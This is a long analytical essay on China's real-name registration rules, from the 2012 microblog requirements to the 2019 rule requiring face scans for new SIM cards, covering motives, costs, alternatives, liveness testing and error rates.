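The surveys that found support for real names conflict with the polls on Sina and QQ, so it is unclear which side the public took. The question is also ambiguous, because a person may want abusive strangers to have to identify themselves but not want to give Sina an identity number. If the favourable surveys are even roughly right, many people found the official reasons believable, but that doesn't show whether those reasons were the real ones.

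### The critics' account

Critics think the government wanted to find and frighten people who criticised it. Human Rights Watch, a New York-based campaign group, called the 2012 Decision "an effort to silence critics and curb anonymity online". It pointed to the Decision's timing. After a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou in July 2011, railway workers buried one of the carriages, and public anger on microblogs helped to force them to dig it up. In August 2012 a photo spread online of Yang Dacai, a safety official in Shaanxi province, smiling at the scene of a deadly bus crash. He lost his job after users found pictures of him wearing several expensive watches. Several well-known activists' microblog accounts disappeared within days of the Decision that December.

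The timing is only weak evidence, because scandals broke on microblogs so often that almost any new rule would have followed one. Wang had also announced the plan more than a year before the Wenzhou crash.

Some Chinese critics suspected self-interest. The columnist Lian Yue wrote in China Digital Times' *The Anonymous Internet is the Citizens' University* that real-name registration was gaining ground partly because important people who had been insulted online supported it. Wang Junxiu, head of the blog company Blogchina, told IPS that when officials spoke of social stability "they must have meant maintain their stability".

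Phelim Kine of Human Rights Watch told IPS that registration changes nothing for a dissident like the artist Ai Weiwei, because the authorities already know who he is. Of the 300 million people to be registered, Kine was worried about those the authorities had never heard of, such as a clerk who has seen her boss take a bribe and is deciding whether to post about it.

In October 2009, fifteen Chinese intellectuals wrote in their Internet Human Rights Declaration that users' freedom of speech "encompasses a right to express themselves anonymously" (CECC translation), and that anonymity lets some authors express their opinions in the way that suits them best. On this view, the state has to justify taking anonymity away even if its motives are good, because anonymity is part of free speech, which China's constitution protects on paper. Human Rights Watch agrees that there is such a right but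 adds that it is not absolute, so the state could still unmask a fraudster.

### Making companies do the work

Lee and Liu explain the rules with their "Network Authoritarian Model", in which the state uses private companies' resources for political surveillance. The government holds companies responsible for what their users do, and the companies comply because they want to keep making money in a huge market. Under the real-name rules, platforms pay to identify users, and the police can then ask for that information.

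Companies were already doing similar work as censors. In 2006, Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* described how some tried to predict what officials would want removed and took it down without being asked. Real-name registration was harder to delegate, and Lee and Liu treat Sina's long delay as a sign of the limits of delegating to companies.

The model describes well how the government got the work done, but it cannot show why. Banks in many countries also check their customers' identities on the state's behalf, to help catch money launderers, and few people would call that authoritarian. In China, however, companies that must identify their users must also police what those users say. The 2012 Decision also required them to "strengthen management of information" that users publish, which according to Human Rights Watch means censorship by private companies. Beijing's microblog rules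 likewise combined registration with content checks.

### Do the rules fit the reasons?

Officials let users keep invented names, which fits an aim of making people traceable much better than one of naming them publicly. If officials had mainly wanted people to be accountable to one another, they could have made everyone post under their real names.

Preventing fraud explains the phone rules fairly well, since swindlers need a phone line to reach victims and the ministry tightened registration as part of its campaigns against phone fraud. It is a poor explanation for the rules on comments. Stealing money through a comment on a news story is hard, yet the secret order on news comments came in 2009, a year before phone registration began. Protecting children is a sensible reason for checks in cafés and games, but not for making adults register before they discuss the news.

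That leaves defamation, rumours and political criticism as reasons for the rules on comments, forums and microblogs. These can be hard to separate in practice. After Hangzhou passed its short-lived rule, one internet user asked in *China Daily* how the city would define a rumour, since people in danger naturally warn their friends before anyone has checked the facts. A local official accused of corruption may call the accusation a rumour, and a registration system helps the police find the accuser whether or not the accusation is true.

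The display of legal names on large accounts since 2023 is weak evidence that officials had wanted public naming all along. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political freedom, links the change to rules issued that July and reports that some people closed their accounts. The authorities could already trace these users, so traceability cannot be the reason. The change shows popular writers' names to their readers, including hostile ones. It may be meant to make influential people more careful, or to help readers judge who is speaking. It came more than a decade after the microblog rules and covers few accounts, so it looks like an addition to the original aim.

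Officials never said that the real-name rules were meant to identify peaceful critics. We can infer that they wanted this from Wang's speech and the way the rules work, though the inference is stronger for online speech than for phones. Whether or not they wanted it, they must have known that registration would make critics easier to find. In May 2007 Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted a blogger who said that the risk of being identified would discourage people from reporting the truth. The legislature could have addressed this worry by requiring the police to get a court order before asking a company for a user's name. It went on to pass the 2012 Decision and then the Cybersecurity Law, whose article on helping the police contains no such requirement.

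## Why did the authorities and companies turn to faces?

Chinese websites could check names against identity numbers years before most of them did so, but a match did not prove that the person registering was the owner of that identity. Anyone could pass the check with a matching name and number they had borrowed, bought or stolen. Face verification offered a way to catch such people by comparing their faces with portraits the police already held, and most customers already carried a camera they could use for the scan.

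### Matching a name to a number

The police had opened their records to paying customers before the 2012 Decision. According to Global Voices' *The Business Behind China's Internet Real Name Registration System* (2013), the Beijing company GZT had been the main contractor since 2004 for the police's national identity verification system, which held the details of 1.3 billion people by 2006. From 2008, an employer could pay five yuan to verify an employee's identity.

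GZT also ran ID5, an identity-checking platform for websites. A user typed a name and identity number into ID5, which compared them with police records and sent a verification code to the user's phone or email address. The user then gave the code to the website. The website did not have to store the personal details, and police who wanted to identify a user could get the information from ID5 instead. The code proved only that someone knew a matching name and number and could read messages sent to a particular phone or email address.

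Sina began comparing names and numbers on Weibo on 1 January 2012. New users whose details did not match could only read posts, according to Marbridge Daily's *Beijing to Complete Microblog Real Name System by March* (2012). In February, Sina's chief executive, Charles Chao, said more than 40 percent of new users had failed the check, according to China Digital Times. We can't tell from this how many were cheating, because some people had probably mistyped a digit and some of those who passed may have used another person's details.

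Users could get around real-name registration in several ways. Lee and Liu describe "ID Card Generator" software, which produced identity numbers for people who did not want to give their own. Websites that checked the police database would normally reject invented numbers, so users there needed a real person's details. Underground businesses sold these to people who wanted to use microblogs anonymously. Other users could borrow a relative's name and number for free.

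If an account is registered in a stranger's name, police who trace a post to it will find someone who has never used it. In this respect, a false registration is worse than none, because with no name on file the police would at least know that they had not found the writer.

Real-name rules also gave thieves more places to steal identities from. Caragliano, in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, describes how hackers took the personal details of 35 million users of Cyworld, a social network in South Korea, where large websites had to verify their users' identity numbers. In China, hackers released the account information of more than six million members of a programmers' forum in 2011. Unlike a password, a Chinese identity number stays with its owner for life, so a thief can keep using a stolen one.

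### What the check cost the companies

Chinese media estimated that ID5 would charge websites two yuan for each user. GZT dismissed this as a rumour but would not give its prices. Global Voices put the usual charge at 0.5 to one yuan. The Next Web's *Chinese microblog Sina Weibo eyes new revenues* (2012) also used the two-yuan figure, then worth about $0.32.

At that price, Sina would have paid about $96 million to check its 300 million accounts once. Its net profit for the last quarter of 2011 was $9.3 million. Even at 0.5 yuan a check, the bill would have been more than twice that profit. Sina could have saved money by leaving out dormant accounts, but it would also have had to pay for data security and for staff to handle failed checks.

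Sina also feared losing users to rivals if it complied first. Caragliano describes the microblog companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by holding back even though all would do better by acting together.

Sina threatened to suspend anonymous Weibo accounts after a registration deadline in March 2012. It had expected 60% of users to be verified by then, according to China Digital Times' *Sina Sees 60% of Weibo Users Verified by Deadline*, but only about 19 million of its 300 million users had registered. The company blocked some functions for the rest and restored them a few days later.

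*Principal-Agent Dilemma in China's Social Media Sector* (Lagerkvist, 2012) found that the companies complied only conditionally, and the state kept them in line with the threat of punishment and with favourable policies for those that cooperated. Companies that objected did so mostly because of the cost of surveillance and its effect on their business, and less because of its effect on freedom. A cheap, quick check would therefore remove much of their resistance, whatever their users thought of it.

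In 2016 Lee and Liu concluded that China did not have "reliable technology capable of effectively executing online identity verification". They added that the government had no concrete plan for carrying out the policy and had not put any organisation in charge of it. GZT's contract suggests they understated what the police had built. But they were right that websites had no reliable way to find out who was registering, because ID5 compared one record with another without checking the person.

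Lee and Liu cite South Korea as an example of a working system. Websites there sent users to a public site to enter their national identification numbers. This settled who should run the check, but a Korean who knew someone else's number could presumably exploit the same weakness.

### What had changed by 2019

By 2019 the phone companies had registered their customers, and the Cybersecurity Law had given websites a stronger reason to register theirs. Face recognition had also become much more accurate. In *Research on security verification technology based on face recognition*, Mao (2022) attributes the improvement to better cameras and deep learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples. Mao dates the technology's commercial success to 2013. Mao works for a Chinese trust company and writes mainly about finance, where customers now use their faces to log in and approve payments.

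More services had also come to depend on phone numbers. More than 3,300 apps used China Mobile Internet's phone-number authentication in June 2019, including Alipay, Douyin, Zhihu and 82 of the 200 most popular apps, according to *Intelligent Connectivity* (2019), a presentation by the company, a subsidiary of the country's largest phone company. The service handled over 1.17 billion authentications a day, up from 130 million in 2017. These are the company's own figures, but the name registered to each phone line would matter even if they were much lower. If a thief registers a line with Li Na's card, every app that relies on that line may treat the thief as Li Na.

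The authorities had a reason to check faces when people bought SIM cards. A single scan at that point could make the name registered to a phone number more reliable for thousands of app companies. Persuading those companies to scan their own users would have revived the old arguments about cost and lost customers.

Vendors now sell comparisons of photos with official portraits, much as GZT sold comparisons of names and numbers. One vendor is CTyun, China Telecom's cloud business. Its customers must compress each photo to between 10 and 40 kilobytes, which is small enough to send over almost any phone connection.

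Prices suggest that companies are paying mostly for the check against official identity records. CTyun charges 3,100 yuan for a million comparisons between two photos that the customer supplies, or about 0.003 yuan each, according to an undated price list. A face check that also verifies the person's registered identity costs one yuan, more than 300 times as much, with a discount of about ten percent for large orders. A developer writing on Tencent Cloud's site reports a smaller gap, with 0.15 yuan for comparing a live face to the portrait on an uploaded card and one yuan for comparing it to the official portrait.

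Comparing two faces therefore costs very little, and most of the one yuan probably pays for access to official records. One yuan is no more than the highest price websites were reportedly paying in 2013 to check a name and number, so a company willing to pay for the old check could get a considerably stronger one for about the same money.

### The argument for using a face

Officials and sellers each gave parts of the case for face checks. Put together, it runs as follows:

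1. A company must know who its user really is.
2. A valid name and number do not show who is presenting them.
3. The company therefore has to check something that people cannot lend or sell.
4. The police already hold a portrait of nearly every adult, and shops and customers have cameras.
5. So the company should compare the customer's face with the portrait.

Chinese law requires companies to obtain their users' true identities, but Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law leaves open how certain they must be. It would be reasonable to require more certainty when more is at stake. Beijing's city government does something like this on its portal's *User authentication* page, telling people to scan their faces when a service "requires more identity information". Someone who lies about their identity could cause a serious loss when claiming a pension, but usually not when commenting on a football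 match. The duty to register commenters is therefore a much weaker reason to scan their faces.

A face check also does not establish who uses the service afterwards. A mother who buys a SIM card for her son will pass the check honestly, but he will use the card.

The claim about names and numbers is the strongest part of the argument, since Li Na's cousin can pass any check of these details by using Li Na's. The claim that people cannot lend their faces is only partly true, because Li Na can go to the shop herself, pass the scan and give her cousin the SIM card. A face check works against thieves and against borrowers who act without the owner's help, but it does little about people who willingly register lines for others, a trade that matters a great deal for fraud.

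A face is not secret either. Li Na shows hers to everyone she meets and may have posted hundreds of pictures of it, so the argument also depends on liveness detection, which the five steps leave out. Mao praises face recognition because it needs no physical contact, is easy to use, and relies on a feature that is stable and unique to each person. But Mao also calls security its biggest bottleneck and warns that failures could endanger people's biometric data and even national security. The stability of a face is also a drawback if someone makes a good copy, because the owner cannot replace the original.

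The police hold the portraits, many of which they took when they issued the second generation of identity cards. In March 2005, a notice from the National Development and Reform Commission and two ministries forbade them to set up portrait-collection systems with companies and charge people for the photos. People sat for these portraits because they needed an identity card, and they could hardly have expected a phone company to use the picture fourteen years later. Whether the company needs their consent is a separate legal question.

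The official portraits also don't include all customers. CTyun's service covers only the second-generation resident identity card, so it cannot check foreigners with passports or visitors from Hong Kong with travel permits, although both can register a SIM. An outdated card photo may be as hard for the software to match as it is for a clerk.

Even if all of this is true, it justifies a face check only if no other method works as well at a similar cost.

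### The alternatives

| Method | Cost | Remote use | Existing records | Resistance to lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk compares customer with card | Staff time | No | Photo on the card | Good if the clerk looks carefully |
| Card-chip reading | A reader, or a phone that can read chips | With a suitable phone | Details on the chip | Poor: anyone with the card can pass |
| Text-message code | Low | Yes | Phone company's customer file | Poor: anyone with the phone or the code can pass |
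| Bank-card matching | A query to a bank or payment company | Yes | Details given to the bank or payment company | Moderate: the details can be shared, but owners have money to lose |
| Fingerprint | A scanner in each shop | Difficult | Police fingerprints, probably incomplete | Strong, unless the owner helps |
| Certificate with a PIN | Low after it has been issued | Yes | None until the person enrols | Poor to moderate: the owner can share the phone and PIN |
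| Face verification | About one yuan at list prices | Yes | Police portraits | Strong, unless the owner helps or a fake succeeds |

A clerk can verify a customer's face without a computer by comparing it with the photo on the ID card. A careful clerk can catch someone using a cousin's card and ask questions when something seems odd. But people are easily distracted, and shops earn money by selling SIM cards, much as internet cafés earned money by letting customers in. A regulator cannot easily find out whether a clerk in a small shop looked at the photo, but it can require a phone company to run every sale through the same software.

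Text-message codes cannot verify identity at the first registration because they rely on a phone line already registered in the right name. Matching a name, an identity number and a phone number has the same weakness, because all three will match if a thief registered the line in the victim's name.

Bank-card matching relies on an identity check that the bank has already done. People also hesitate to share details that could give others access to their savings, which adds a safeguard. However, people without a bank card cannot use this method, and a thief with the details of a stolen card may still pass.

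Fingerprints are the closest alternative to faces. People cannot give them to someone else, and the police now take them from applicants for identity cards. But cards issued without fingerprints stay valid for years, so the police may have had no prints for a large share of adults in 2019. Shops would also have needed scanners. The fingerprint sensor on a customer's phone would not have helped much, because it normally recognises whoever set up the phone and does not check prints against police records.

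A certificate with a PIN, such as the internet ID, can spare its holder from showing a face each time, but it first has to be given to the right person. For the internet ID, that check includes a face scan. According to an enrolment guide from China University of Petroleum, applicants hold their card against the phone, which reads the chip, and then pass a liveness test while the app compares their face with the card photo. After that they confirm a phone number and choose an eight-character passcode.

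A shop can also combine methods, using a chip reader to catch forged cards and a face check to catch borrowed ones.

Face scans compare best with the other methods when the customer is at home. No clerk is there to look at her, she has no police-grade fingerprint scanner, and someone else could get through with a borrowed code or number. But the December 2019 rule applied in shops, where a clerk could compare the customer with her ID card. The argument for using software there is mainly that clerks may be careless or shops may have a reason to let customers through. That is plausible after the trouble with black cards, but it is a narrower argument than the one for scanning people online.

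### Payments and games

Payment companies had already moved from matching records to scanning faces. WeChat Pay's July 2015 manual for verifying real-name information described a check that other businesses could run on their customers. The business sent the customer's WeChat identifier, name and identity number, and WeChat Pay reported whether they matched the details the customer had given when linking a bank card. Someone who had taken over the account and knew the owner's identity number could pass this check.

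In December 2019, the month the SIM card rule took effect, Biometric Update's *China introduces facial recognition for WeChat transfers* reported that face scans were also coming into use for sending money. The argument is easier to accept for payments than for phone lines. Li Na wants the check to succeed, because an impostor who passes can take her money. The payment company can also ask for a scan when a transfer looks suspicious, whereas a phone shop scans her once and can't tell who is using the line a year later. The shop's scan also protects her by making it harder for a thief to open a line in her name, but that benefit is less obvious to her when she is waiting to buy a SIM card.

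In online games, real-name rules were meant to keep children from playing too much. From 2010 the Ministry of Culture required players to enter a name and identity number, but children bought adults' numbers online and opened several accounts. A company that discovered a false registration could wipe out the player's levels and equipment, but it could not tell from an adult's genuine name and number that a child was using them. In late 2019 the regulator for publishing, which had taken over games, again told companies to register every player under a valid identity.

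A face scan seems well suited to stopping a child from playing under a parent's identity, since a twelve-year-old can remember her father's identity number but does not look like him. Yet if the game scans a face only when someone opens an account, the father can do it and then hand her the phone. To catch her, the company has to scan whoever is playing, perhaps in the middle of a game, and again on other nights. The same is true of any service that wants to know who is using an account and not just who opened it, so the argument for a single scan can easily extend to repeated scans.

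A game company also needs to know less than a phone company, because it only has to find out whether the player is an adult. But comparing the player's face with a police portrait confirms their full identity. Someone who thinks children should play less could still object to this method.

### The engineers and the sellers

Phone companies were working on face checks before the ministry ordered them. *Key technologies and application of artificial intelligence in telecom real-name system* (2019), published in a Chinese telecoms journal that May, cites the State Council's and MIIT's real-name requirements as a reason for its proposed system. The system reads the text in a photo of an identity card, compares the customer's face with a portrait and checks whether the face is live. The article also covers attacks on such systems and reports that the proposed system was effective and efficient,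 though this is the designers' own assessment.

The engineers' second reason was that phone companies needed to change how they did business. An online check lets a company sign up customers who never visit a shop, so the companies had a commercial use for face verification apart from any legal duty, much as app companies had for automatic phone-number checks. By December 2019 some operators were already scanning faces in their shops, according to TechRadar's *China introduces mandatory facial recognition for new mobile users*.

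Sellers also used the real-name rules to promote their products. CTyun's sales page for real-name verification cites the CAC's rules on account names and the publishing regulator's rule on games, then offers a package of liveness detection and card reading. The page describes both rules as requiring users to register their true identities, and neither description mentions faces. CTyun also recommends the product for social security checks, visitor registration and self-service machines in government offices, where it would save staff time and spare people from queuing.

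On the same page, CTyun cites an industry forecast that spending on identity authentication in China would approach 30 billion yuan in 2022. It says live-face checks make up about ten percent of all identity checks and concludes that they are worth nearly three billion yuan a year. But they may not account for ten percent of the spending, especially when some checks cost hundreds of times as much as others. The estimate is a sales claim, and it is better evidence of CTyun's hopes than of actual spending.

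Each stricter rule brought more business to companies that sold verification. China Telecom had to verify its own phone customers, and it also sold verification to others through CTyun. Earlier, Chinese media had expected GZT to have a monopoly on checking names and numbers once the 2012 Decision took full effect.

The ministry also had an interest in promoting face recognition. Mao reports that in 2019 MIIT published draft guidance on developing the cybersecurity industry that supported using the technology to verify identity. MIIT made phone companies use it the same year. This does not show that sellers persuaded the ministry to write the rule, since officials may just as well have seen face scans working in some shops and decided to require them in all shops.

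In September 2019, MIIT issued a notice telling phone companies to use "artificial intelligence" and other technical methods to verify new customers in their shops from 1 December, according to an AFP report in Inquirer, *China introduces mandatory face scans for phone users* (2019). Martin's *China launches face scans for new phones* (2019) reports that a source at China Unicom, another of the big three phone companies, called the new step "portrait matching".

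Accounts of its purpose differ. Digital Watch's *Chinese users to pass facial recognition test* gives the aim as making sure that the identity card belongs to the applicant, and adds that the authorities hoped to reduce phone and internet fraud. A face scan at the counter is well suited to checking who owns the card. Kou (2019), in *China's endeavor to promote facial recognition*, an article for the *People's Daily* website, describes a broader aim of ensuring that people's devices are linked to their real identities. A single scan on the day of the sale does less to achieve that, since phones and SIM cards change hands.

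## How does the face scan for a SIM card work?

Shop staff or an app scans the customer's identity card, films the customer's face and tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Software then compares the face with a photo of the cardholder. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) made this check compulsory for new customers in phone shops from 1 December 2019. Some phone companies had started earlier, and online sellers already had to check buyers by video.

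### The notice of 27 September 2019

Phone companies had about two months to introduce portrait comparison throughout their "physical channels", according to CnTechPost's *Facial recognition will be required to get a phone number in China* (2019). Shanghaibang (2019), a Korean-language news site drawing on a Chinese technology outlet, gives the fullest account of the rest of the notice.

By the end of November, companies were to add a term to their contracts forbidding customers to resell SIM cards. They also had to use posters, advertisements and text messages to tell people to buy only from official outlets. Shanghaibang describes the contract term as a recommendation, but the International Institute of Communications' *Facial Recognition Now Mandatory for New Mobile Subscribers in China* (2019), which relies on Reuters, calls it a requirement.

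From 1 December, customers could also ask at a shop which numbers were registered in their names. The company was supposed to investigate at once any number a customer had not opened. This could uncover old frauds, which a face scan of new customers cannot do. Kou mentions a Beijing man who said in October 2019 that impostors had used his identity to get 52 SIM cards.

That should already have been difficult. In November 2016, MIIT told companies to recheck anyone holding five or more of their SIM cards, and it restricted customers who reached that number. At five cards per company, the impostors would have needed at least eleven companies, so either they used many small resellers or some companies ignored the limit.

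The ministry said it wanted to prevent identity theft and the resale of SIM cards, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site. The face scan deals with identity theft, but to prevent resale the ministry relied on the contract term, which a company can enforce only if it finds out that a customer has sold her card.

### A face test for the whole internet?

Some foreign reports described a much broader rule. *Chinese citizens to be required to undergo facial recognition test*, an Inquirer article that credits *The Epoch Times*, said people in China would have to pass a face test "to gain access to the internet". CircleID's *China to Require Face Scan for Internet Access and New Phone Numbers* (2019) made a similar claim. VentureBeat (2019) wrote that anyone buying a new smartphone would need a face test, and that this applied to all of China's 850 million internet users "without exception".

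The rule applied to new phone lines. An AFP report carried by NDTV specifies new phone users registering at "offline outlets", and RNZ's *China to introduce face scans for mobile phone users* (2019), a BBC report, refers to new mobile and mobile data contracts. Someone who already had a working SIM card could keep using it without a scan, even in a new handset.

The face scan is for people getting a new number, and hundreds of millions of existing users did not have to show their faces. It can indirectly affect internet access, because a new customer whose apps all ask for a phone number may find it hard to get online without the scan. Nearly everyone in China who uses the internet does so on a phone, so it is understandable that people mistake the scan for a requirement to go online.

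Existing customers faced some pressure to correct their records. CircleID quotes a Gizmodo report that MIIT wanted companies to check that mobile and landline numbers were registered under real names and cut off any that were not. A Beijing Telecom employee told Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, that the company was sending account holders reminders to "upgrade their registration" and hoped they would comply. The employee did not mention a deadline for face scans.

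The rule did not extend to Hong Kong either. Shop staff there told Radio Free Asia in December 2019 that mainland residents could still buy a local SIM card with a passport and a 1,000 yuan deposit. China Mobile's Hong Kong shop sold a card with two numbers, one for the mainland and one that avoided the mainland's internet censorship. The staff took a customer's photo for their records but said they did not use it for face recognition.

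### Who checked faces before December 2019?

Live checks were first required for online sales. MIIT told companies in 2016 to verify online customers with live video or similar methods, since no clerk would see them. The same instructions required shop staff to read the identity card electronically, check the details online, and take and keep a photo of the customer. This was three years before the face scan became compulsory, and the instructions did not require software to compare the photo with anything.

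Some shops then began making the comparison before the ministry told them to. Sun (2019), in *Face Scans for Mobile Users*, interviewed a sales agent for China Unicom whose superiors had him install a new app in July 2019. He had to photograph customers' identity cards and upper bodies and record the customers saying numbers in Mandarin. Sun wrote for *Bitter Winter*, a magazine about religious freedom and human rights that is strongly critical of the Chinese government, and most of the people quoted are unnamed. The agent's account of the app is still believable because the steps closely resemble those other news outlets reported. Sixth Tone reports that customers in Beijing were using face-scanning kiosks by October.

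Until the December rule, people buying a SIM card from home faced a stricter technical check than those buying one at a counter.

### At the counter

Suppose Li Na buys her SIM card in a shop. The clerk puts her identity card on a reader, which copies her details into the company's system. A camera then films her face while she follows instructions from the clerk or on the screen. At one shop in the eastern province of Zhejiang, customers had to turn their heads, nod, blink and read out several digits in Mandarin, according to the Chinese version of Sun's article. The China Unicom customer service representative whom Martin cites mentioned only turning the head and blinking.

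These instructions are the liveness test. A printed photo cannot blink, and tilting it changes the shape of the whole face together, whereas a real nose moves in relation to the ears as the head turns. A video of Li Na could show her blinking, so some systems ask her to read digits that she could not have known in advance, which an earlier recording would not show her reading.

Software can also look for signs of a fake that do not depend on the customer's movements. Mao reviews methods that examine the texture of an image or use several wavelengths of light, because paper and screens reflect light differently from skin. The hardest fakes to catch can respond to instructions, so asking the customer to read digits is much less useful against them. For example, software can put Li Na's face over an impostor's while he moves and speaks.

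If Li Na passes, the software compares her face with the reference photo. If they match, the company activates her number. A sign in one China Telecom shop listed "live-body verification + portrait comparison" among four steps of registration. Sixth Tone reports that the whole process took about five minutes at the kiosks in Beijing.

She can also register at home through a phone company's app by photographing her identity card and uploading a six-second video of her face. If she orders a card for delivery, she may have to do the scan when it arrives. A Shanghai Telecom employee told Radio Free Asia that customers had to sign for the card at the door and then pass a face scan. The scan prevents someone who intercepts the package from simply using the card.

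Sales agents who earn a small commission on each SIM card have good reason not to skip the scan if they expect to be caught. Sun's source at China Unicom said that local police often made undercover checks and that the company had fined a colleague 5,000 yuan, about $710, for activating a number without taking the required photos. At China Mobile's branch in Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang, franchise shops paid a deposit of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan and could lose it for breaking the registration rules.

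Phone shops still have to scan new customers' faces in 2026, but the most detailed public descriptions of the steps date from 2019. Companies can change their software or customer instructions without a new ministry rule.

### From a picture to a score

Face verification software first finds the face in each picture and lines up the eyes, nose and mouth. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. Engineers train the network on many photos of the same people until two photos of one person usually produce similar lists and photos of different people do not. The software compares these lists instead of comparing the pictures dot by dot, because Li Na's hair, expression and lighting will differ from those in her card photo.

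The software then calculates how similar the two lists are. One common method is to scale each list to a length of one, multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. A total of 1 means that the lists are identical. Here is a made-up example with only two numbers in each list:

- Li Na's card photo: (0.6, 0.8)
- Li Na at the counter: (0.8, 0.6)
- Her cousin at the counter: (1.0, 0.0)

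Li Na scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 against her card photo. Her cousin scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.0 = 0.60. If the company sets the threshold at 0.80, Li Na passes and her cousin fails.

Someone has to choose that threshold. *人脸实名认证开发文档*, a developer manual from the Chinese data vendor Juhe, describes a service that compares an uploaded picture with the photo in the identity card database and returns a similarity score out of 100 or 1,000. The service also returns a result code. The code for a successful comparison means only that the name and number match and that the software managed to compare two faces. The developer has to check the score to judge whether the faces belong to the same person. A careless shop could easily treat the code as a pass and let the cousin through.

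The phone companies might not use Juhe's service, and the 2019 reports do not give the companies' thresholds or describe what happens when a scan scores just below one. A company could refuse the customer, ask for another scan or have an employee compare the pictures. Quartz's account of the notice does not suggest that the ministry prescribed a particular score or procedure.

### Which photo, and who keeps the new one?

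The shop could compare Li Na's face with the photo printed on her card, the copy on its chip or the portrait in the police database. The reports all describe software that checks her against her identity document, but they don't specify which of the three images it uses, and companies may differ. The printed photo is the weakest choice, because a forger can replace it. The chip is much harder to alter, and a shop can read it without contacting the police. A comparison with the police database also catches a forged card, but whoever runs the database then learns that someone is checking Li Na's identity at that moment.

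There is better evidence that companies keep the new picture. Since 2016, MIIT had required them to keep photos taken in the shop. On 14 October 2019, China Unicom's Wenzhou branch repeated the instruction to "take and save photos of the users on the spot" for new landline, mobile and internet customers, according to Sun. It is unclear whether the two-year rule for registration records also applies to the video, the voice recording or the template. A template can be as sensitive as a photo if someone has the software to search with it.

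Sun's source at China Unicom said that all images went to the company, MIIT and the police database. He may have been right, but a sales agent sees what his app asks for and not necessarily where the files go. His story about the fine gives his claim some support, since he said that somebody noticed the missing photos after the agent had sent in the customer's information. That shows that someone at a higher level than the shop checked the files, but it could have been only the company.

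The police can probably get the pictures even if they do not receive them automatically, because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help them with investigations. They also need the pictures less than some critics assumed. Yin Jun, a research director at the surveillance company Dahua, told Radio Free Asia that its systems could already track any face on a national identity card and plot the person's movements over the past week. If so, police cameras could recognise Li Na before she entered a phone shop.

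The blogger and activist Zhou Shuguang told Radio Free Asia that the scans would give the authorities better images than the small, ageing photos on identity cards. This would be true only if the police receive the scans or ask for them.

Criminals could also be interested in the face scans. Radio Free Asia cites a *Beijing News* report that sellers were openly advertising collections of face photos online, with 24,000 photos for about 3,000 yuan. Those photos may not have come from phone companies, but a stolen phone company file would be worth more than a photo alone because it would link the face to a name, an identity number and a working phone line.

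### Foreigners, and people whose scans fail

If a customer has no resident identity card, a shop can compare the customer's face with the photo in their passport or travel permit, either by eye or with software. This works only if the document is genuine. The 2019 reports do not describe a separate national procedure for foreigners.

Beijing's model phone contract, *北京市电话通信业务入网服务合同* (2015), allows people to buy a SIM card for someone else, but a face scan also complicates this. If Li Na buys a SIM card for her grandmother, her face will not match her grandmother's ID card, so the shop has to scan the grandmother separately or accept a scan of Li Na as the agent. A scan of Li Na shows who came to the shop, but not whether her grandmother agreed.

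Sun's source said that some elderly customers did not speak Mandarin and could not read out the numbers in the liveness test at the required speed, so they sometimes had to try a dozen times. These customers were who they claimed to be, and the software might have matched their faces easily, but they first had to pass a test designed for Mandarin speakers. An obvious alternative would be to ask them to turn their heads.

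Mao notes that poor lighting, an awkward camera angle or too much distance can also spoil a scan. A clerk can fix all of these by moving the customer, but he can do less about an old photo. The customer may then need a new identity card before she can get a phone number, because an agent who fears a fine will probably be reluctant to approve her on his own judgment.

### How often would the software be wrong?

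The software makes a false match when it accepts two different people as the same person, which lets an impostor open a line in someone else's name. It can also fail to recognise two pictures of one person, called a false non-match, and turn away a legitimate customer. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common.

Kou defends the technology's accuracy by noting that Chinese start-ups took the top five places in a 2018 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is good evidence that China had some of the best algorithms at the time, but it doesn't give the error rate in a particular phone shop, where a clerk may be comparing a badly lit customer with a fifteen-year-old photo. The 2019 reports don't include the phone companies' error rates, and a newer laboratory test couldn't replace them either.

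The following example therefore uses invented rates. Suppose that the software has a false non-match rate of 0.3 percent and a false match rate of 0.1 percent, and that each applicant gets one attempt:

| Hypothetical applicants | Number | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | 1,000,000 | 997,000 | 3,000 |
| Impostors with another person's card | 1,000 | About 1 | About 999 |
| People who register truthfully and then sell the SIM card | 10,000 | About 9,970 | About 30 |

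Here the software stops 999 of every 1,000 impostors. But honest customers vastly outnumber impostors, so about three quarters of the people it refuses are the rightful owners of their cards, and a clerk who treated every failed scan as attempted fraud would usually be wrong.

People who sell their SIM cards pass the scan at the same rate as honest customers because each one is the person on the ID card. Even a perfect system would let all 10,000 through. The real number of sellers may be much higher or lower than in this example.

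If people can repeat the scan, many of the 3,000 honest customers would pass on a second try in better light, though those with outdated photos might keep failing. Impostors would also get more chances. If each of ten attempts had an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, about ten of the 1,000 impostors would eventually get through instead of one. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because an impostor who looks nothing like the card photo is likely to fail every time.

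The false match rate usually measures how often the software matches two strangers picked at random, but a thief with a pile of stolen cards can pick the one that looks most like him, and Li Na's cousin may look like her. A company would need to test its software on relatives and lookalikes to know how well it stops them. A fake that gets past the liveness test is a separate problem, since a good enough copy of Li Na's face should match her card photo.

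### How people reacted in 2019

The Chinese press paid little attention to the notice in September, according to the BBC report on RNZ, but hundreds of people on social media objected. Many worried more about data leaks than surveillance. One user of the microblog Weibo wrote that thieves used to know your name, and "in the future they'll know what you look like". More than 1,000 people liked the comment. Another user, who often received scam calls from people who knew their name and address, asked whether the callers would now know their face too.

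Others criticised the state. One wrote that people were "being more and more strictly monitored" and asked what the government was afraid of, and another complained that the public had not consented. Chinascope summarises a Radio Free Asia report from the day of the notice in which critics warned that tighter control would be counterproductive and could provoke rebellion, though no rebellion over SIM cards followed. A China Unicom customer in Zhejiang told Sun that buying a SIM card had become too complicated and gave up.

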